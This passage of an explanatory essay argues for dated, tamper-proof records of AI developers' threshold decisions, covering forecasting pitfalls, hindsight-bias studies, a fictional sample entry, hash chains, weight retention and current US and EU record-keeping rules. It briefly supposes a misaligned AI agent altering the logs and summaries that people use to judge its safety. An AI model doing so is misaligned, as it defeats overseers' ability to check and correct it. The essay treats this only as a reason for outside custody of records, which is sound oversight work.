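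METR has also tried asking about research acceleration directly. It published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), fifteen months before its report on Anthropic. At the time, METR described significant disagreement about the subject and expected that AI agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. Interviews conducted now could not recover those views nearly as well.

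### Where forecasts fall short

A forecast is hard to grade if nobody can tell whether the event happened. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The definition is precise, but no company will fire its technical staff to test whether it has been met.

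Small changes in wording matter too. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for events a few years away. Her earliest milestone is the point at which AI could make any progress in research without people. She doubts that anyone would notice when AI reached it, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it. Even if AI reached this milestone, there would probably be no measurement date for it.

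Developers' own predictions have been less precise. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to supply a more precise definition before he could put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. He also wanted Anthropic to make intermediate predictions, which would let people discover an error early enough to affect a decision.

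Even a detailed forecast can get opposite grades on different measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing people. When its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded its predictions for 2025, the prediction about how much AI would speed up research scored badly, apparently because it was too high. By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought research acceleration was several months ahead of the scenario. Twelve days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the scenario had enormously exaggerated AI's abilities. Using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, he calculated that its figures for the length of task AI could do with 80% success were more than 110 times too high.

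Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right, since Mowshowitz was discussing the pace of progress at Anthropic and Naam was discussing how reliably AI does messy work at two different companies. A later judge has to use the prediction that matches the threshold in question. Anthropic's research threshold concerns the pace of progress, so Naam's figures do not show that the company declared it too early.

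Forecasters also rarely make the decisions being judged. Forecasts by Cotra and Greenblatt can show what well-informed outsiders expected, but a developer has unreleased models and internal measurements. If outsiders put the chance of a dangerous ability at 5% while the company's own staff put it at 40%, the company can't defend its decision by citing the outsiders' figure. Likewise, an outsider's correct hunch doesn't show that the company had evidence it should have acted on.

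The easiest mistake is to quote only the forecasts that came true. Suppose 200 people publish a guess about next year's pace of progress, and each has a 5% chance of being close by luck alone. About ten of them will be close, and a journalist who interviews only those ten will conclude that the result was obvious. To avoid this, the journalist needs a list of forecasters drawn up before the result, and all of their forecasts.

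In January, Cotra published a list of five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by December, such as organising a child's birthday party, and a list of five that it probably still wouldn't, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% sure of each forecast, so she expected to get one wrong on each list. A critic could quote the error on the first list to show that she was too excited about AI, or the error on the second to show that she was too complacent, even though two errors in ten would match her stated confidence.

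## What a usable record of a threshold would contain

Anyone in 2028 who wants to know what people expected of an AI model in 2026 will probably read an account written by someone who already knew what the model went on to do. Wikipedia is a good place to check how reliable such accounts are, because it keeps old versions of its articles. For example, its article on the Fukushima nuclear plant existed before the 2011 tsunami wrecked the plant, so psychologists can compare what volunteers wrote before and after the disaster.

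### Why later histories are not enough

German psychologists made this comparison for many kinds of event and found no hindsight bias in most of the articles. According to *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019), the bias appeared in articles about disasters but not other events, such as elections. After a disaster, volunteer editors had selected and presented information in a way that made the event look more likely and easier to foresee.

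These articles also affect their readers. *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures* reports two studies, one of 446 people from six countries and one of 144 Americans and Vietnamese. Participants read either the earlier or the later version of the Fukushima article, then judged how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the disaster had been. The later version increased their hindsight bias.

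Wikipedia requires neutral language and reliable sources, but these rules don't prevent hindsight bias. Von der Beck explains in *I knew it all along* (2018) that an author can follow both and still mislead, because someone who wants to explain a disaster looks for facts that lead up to it and may never consider the others. In her experiments, people with more hindsight bias wrote more biased articles. Working in a group doesn't reliably prevent this, since earlier studies had found groups to be at least as biased as individuals. An official inquiry with several members and hundreds of footnotes could make the same mistake.

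None of this research concerned AI. If its findings also apply to AI, a later history of a model that crossed a threshold quietly may be fairly accurate, while a history of the attack on Hugging Face is likely to make the attack look more foreseeable than it was.

Once people have a plausible guess about what happened, it is already too late to record what they had expected, even if nobody has confirmed the guess. After flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the public soon had theories about its fate that nobody could confirm. In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge. An OpenAI engineer who had heard of an intrusion at Hugging Face and suspected a connection might already have been biased when she wrote down on July 17 what she had expected of the agents.

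A later judge therefore needs a contemporaneous record, meaning a dated document written before the outcome was known and unaltered since. Investigators can't always make up for a missing one. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Boeing also had no paperwork for the factory job in which workers had removed the panel and put it back without its bolts.

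### From errors to contents

A record of a threshold should contain the details needed to avoid the mistakes people make without one. Companies rewrite their thresholds, so the record should include the exact wording in force, the version number, the reason for the latest change, and whether any model was close to the threshold when the wording changed.

A judge needs to know how hard the testers tried in order to separate the date when a model had an ability from the date when someone could have found it. The record should therefore list the tools, hours and money the testers used, and the methods they knew about but didn't try. It should also give error ranges for the results, or a later reader will treat a rough estimate as exact.

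The testers should also choose the pass mark before they see the results. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, only 2 did. The drop from 57% to 8% is large enough to take seriously, though other changes in how researchers ran trials may have contributed.

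People misremember their own forecasts, so everyone involved in the decision should write down their probabilities separately, before meeting to discuss it. The record should include each person's role, because a head of testing who has read the logs knows things that a chief executive who has read a summary does not. Each person should give one probability that the model is over the threshold with today's methods, and another that somebody will later find a way to get it over.

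The record should include dissent. After a disaster, journalists look for the employee who objected, and she appears to have foreseen it. Judging whether she did requires knowing, among other things, how often she had objected to releases that went well. The company therefore needs to record every objection and make an entry for every model, including those that worry nobody.

The most unusual item is evidence the team considered but judged unimportant. Knowing an outcome changes which facts seem to matter, so if the team records only the facts it found important, a later judge may conclude that it overlooked the others. The team can't list everything it ignored, but it can list what someone raised and the others set aside, and briefly explain why.

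Finally, the record needs the decision, the name or role of whoever made it, and their reasons. A judge who doesn't know the reasons will be tempted to infer them from the outcome.

### A sample entry

In the earlier example, a fictional company tested a model on forty practice networks in February and released it in March. In September, thieves robbed a hospital using the model and a planning method that academics had published in July. The table shows the entry the company could have made before the release.

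| Part of the record | Entry 14, February 26 |
|---|---|
| Threshold | "Can break into a well-defended office network without human help." Version 2, in force since November 3. Version 1 had "company network"; we changed it because testers disagreed about whether a two-person shop counted. No model was in testing at the time. |
| Pass mark | 8 of 40 practice networks. Set on January 12, before testing. |
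| Result | 3 of 40, or 7.5%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2% and 20%. |
| Elicitation | Two testers, six days, standard tools, three attempts per network. No extra training. Not tried: better planning tools, which would take two more weeks. |
| Chance that the model is over the threshold with today's methods | Head of testing 8%, head of security 5%, product manager 1%. |
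| Chance that someone outside gets it over within a year | Head of testing 20%, head of security 15%, product manager 2%. |
| Dissent | The head of testing considers the work unfinished and wants the two weeks. |
| Evidence set aside | In two runs the model left itself notes and resumed from them (it still failed). The previous model broke into no networks (too few tests to call it a trend). An online post praises a free planning tool (no gain in an hour's trial). The test system raised nine alerts (all traced to backup software). |
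| Decision | Release on March 9 with ordinary safeguards. Made by the chief executive. |
| Grounds | The result is below the pass mark, and we expect a rival to launch in March. |
| What would change the decision | An outside report of 8 or more networks. We will retest by June 1. |
| What we have heard about misuse | Nothing. Nobody outside the company has used the model. |

After the theft, the head of testing may sincerely remember giving a much higher figure than 20%, an error that Fischhoff and Beyth's students tended to make. Her entry shows that she thought such misuse unlikely but far from negligible. This is a stronger criticism of the company than it sounds, because a 20% chance of helping burglars into office networks justifies more than ordinary safeguards.

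An investigator who knows about July's planning method will probably pick out the notes that the model left itself, which were a real clue. But the entry also lists three other items that somebody might have thought important, and the testers set the notes aside because the model failed in both runs. The investigator can still argue that this was a poor reason, but the entry shows that the testers considered the notes.

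The entry helps the company because nobody in it put the chance that the model was over the threshold in February above 8%, so the managers did not release a model that their own staff believed had crossed it. It also lists a rival's launch as one of two reasons for refusing a modest request, which hurts the company. If the company failed to retest by June 1, that would be a separate failure, and the entry would make it easy to prove.

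### Protecting the record from its owner

A company that has just suffered a disaster has a motive to alter its old documents to make itself look better. One protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret document today and the document itself years later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

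The date has to come from outside the company. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time it arrived. The hash can also be printed in a newspaper. In 1995, a company called Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where nobody could change it later without altering every copy.

Hashes have weaknesses that a dishonest company could exploit. It could write twenty contradictory entries, publish twenty hashes and later reveal only the entry that looks wise. To prevent this, the company can number its entries and calculate each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

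hash of entry 14 = H(entry 14, random number, hash of entry 13),

where H is the method of calculation. Outsiders can then see that entry 13 exists and ask for it. The random number stops them from guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a very short entry contained only "crossed" or "not crossed" could calculate the hash of each and see which matched.

A hash also can't restore a deleted file or prove that its contents were true, so a third party should hold a full copy. This might be a regulator, a court or an archive, with instructions to release the copy on a date set in advance or after a serious incident. A company that can choose when to release its files will release the flattering ones first.

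Outside custody of the record may matter more as AI does more of the work. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used inside a company could manipulate the evidence people use to assess their safety. If agents keep the logs and write the summaries, a misaligned agent might be able to change both, but it would have a much harder time changing a copy on a machine it cannot reach.

### Keeping the model itself

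A written entry can only include results from tests that somebody had thought of when it was written. If the company also keeps the model's weights, later testers can run new tests. Storing the weights costs little, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Security is expensive, however, because the company has to protect the weights from thieves for as long as it keeps them.

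In the invented case, investigators could test the March model twice. In the first trial, testers who don't know how the thieves got in should have two weeks with the model and only the tools available in February. This would show whether the time the managers refused would have made a difference. Investigators would then add July's planning method to confirm that the model had the ability all along.

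To reproduce what users could do with a model, investigators need its weights, the developer's standing instructions to it, the software around it, and the filters and their settings. For example, no test of Claude's weights could have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were switched off on the platforms for outside workers.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because researchers can still learn from old models. The commitment is valuable, but Anthropic holds the weights and decides who may test them, and the commitment would lapse if the company failed, when outsiders might most want to investigate.

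### What developers have to keep in late 2026

Developers already publish some of the sample entry's contents in their changelogs and risk reports. Anthropic has also published goals for its safety work and promises to "openly grade our progress" against them. But a risk report normally gives one verdict on behalf of the whole company, so readers seldom learn what probability the head of testing would have given, or who disagreed.

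California and the European Union now require some of these documents. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, was enacted in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a summary of the law, developers must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a short reason. Anthropic explained its May 2026 change to the higher biological threshold in one vague line, which would probably meet this requirement.

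Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and to keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another written schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries.

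The EU's rules are more detailed. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, and its drafters expected the safety rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to send a report on a new model to the European AI Office, a regulator, by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer can redact the report only on the basis of national security law. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still give its reasons for going ahead by the original deadline.

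The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the code's separate duty to document a model's technical design and training data. The table shows how long developers must keep records under each set of rules.

| Rules | What developers must keep | How long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The full text of documents they published with redactions | 5 years | The public sees the redacted text and, where possible, the reason for the redactions |
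| EU code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | The AI Office, on request |
| EU code, safety chapter | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| EU code, transparency chapter | A standard form covering design, data, computing power and energy use | At least 10 years | The AI Office and companies that build on the model, on request |
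| White House Accord | None of its four commitments is about keeping records | No period | A committee of the company's board receives reports |

The EU code comes closest to the sample entry. A developer must explain in its report how testers elicited the model's abilities, why the risk is acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. In its safety framework, it must estimate when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its current models, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. The developer makes these judgments before the outcome is known, and the AI Office holds a copy that the developer can't quietly revise.

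Developers must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, they partly make up for the lack of any requirement to list evidence that staff thought irrelevant. But if a warning sign appears in 1% of test runs, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including it. The AI Office can ask for more, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

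The code is weakest on decisions. Developers must keep track of their key decisions about risk, but they don't have to keep that information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request". The AI Office is most likely to ask after something has gone wrong. Staff would then choose which old emails explain a decision when they already know how it turned out, as Wikipedia's volunteers do after a disaster. The code also doesn't require anyone to keep model weights, since developers must protect them only until they publish or securely delete them.

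The White House Accord, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is about supervision. Mascellino (2026) lists its four commitments in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

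An auditor's dated report could still be a good record if the auditor is independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who counts as independent, so a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. The EU code does include a definition, which excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through its management.

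Five years may also be too short. Italy's highest court ruled on the L'Aquila case more than six years after the earthquake, and historians argued about Pearl Harbor for decades. A company normally has to keep the relevant documents once a lawsuit begins, so the greater loss would be the records of models that caused no harm. Nobody sues over those models, but later judges need their records for comparison.

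### Would people still write honestly?

A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against almost everything in the sample entry. California's case against OpenAI depends heavily on what the company knew beforehand, and a note reading "20%, wants two more weeks" would greatly help the state. Employees who expect their doubts to be read aloud in court may stop writing them down, or discuss them only by phone.

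American aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report hazards, but many distrusted a regulator that could also punish them. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. NASA has since received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people write more when a neutral body holds what they write. However, it is easier to report a near-collision than to put in writing that you think your chief executive is wrong.

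Aviation law also separates facts from opinions. In a lawsuit for damages, the parties can use the facts that federal accident investigators gathered, but not the investigating board's conclusions about the cause. A similar rule for AI could let courts see test results, dates and decisions while keeping employees' probability estimates out of claims for damages. But it would exclude some of the best evidence against the invented company, the head of testing's 20% estimate. A compromise would be to let a safety inquiry see the estimates at once and a court see them only if the company claims that nobody expected trouble.

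Existing rules give honest writers a little protection. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company with a dated record can show those circumstances much more easily. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A complete account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to anyone trying to build one, and a central archive of such accounts would attract thieves and foreign governments. Publishing only a hash reveals nothing, so the danger comes from the full copies. The company could store the most dangerous methods separately under tighter security, with only a reference to them in the main entry. Commercial secrets are easier to handle because they lose their value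 over time. The forecasts Anthropic withheld when it announced that it had met its research threshold would probably be of little use to a rival by 2031, but they would still help a historian judge the announcement.

Some staff will use their forecasts to protect themselves, for example by giving every model a 30% chance of being dangerous and objecting to every release, so that they have a warning on record whatever happens. Scoring the forecasts makes this less attractive. If one model in ten turns out to be over the threshold, someone who always answers 10% gets a better average Brier score than someone who always answers 30% (0.09 against 0.13). Scoring works only for questions that eventually have an answer, so "Will an outside tester break into eight of the forty networks by June?" is a better question than "Is the model dangerous?"

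The last worry is that a company that keeps every record will be unable to find the ones it needs. The EU code addresses the opposite risk, that information about an incident would be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone realised that it mattered. Both problems are real, and the answer is to keep the raw logs but put a short entry like the sample on top of them, since people can read two pages for every model.

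AI makes the logs searchable, which helps investigators but can also mislead them. An investigator who asks an AI system to find every sign that agents were communicating in June will get a long and alarming list. She should run the same search on months in which nothing happened and compare the results. That comparison takes an afternoon with complete logs, but the officers who investigated Pearl Harbor could hardly have attempted it.

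Somebody also has to check the records. Medical researchers have publicly registered their plans for years, but when a team led by the physician Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in leading journals against those plans, only nine had reported their results as promised. The journals' editors could have made the same comparison before publication. For an AI company's records, someone such as the outside auditor would need to be assigned to check each year whether the company did the retests it had promised and whether its later reports match its original entries.
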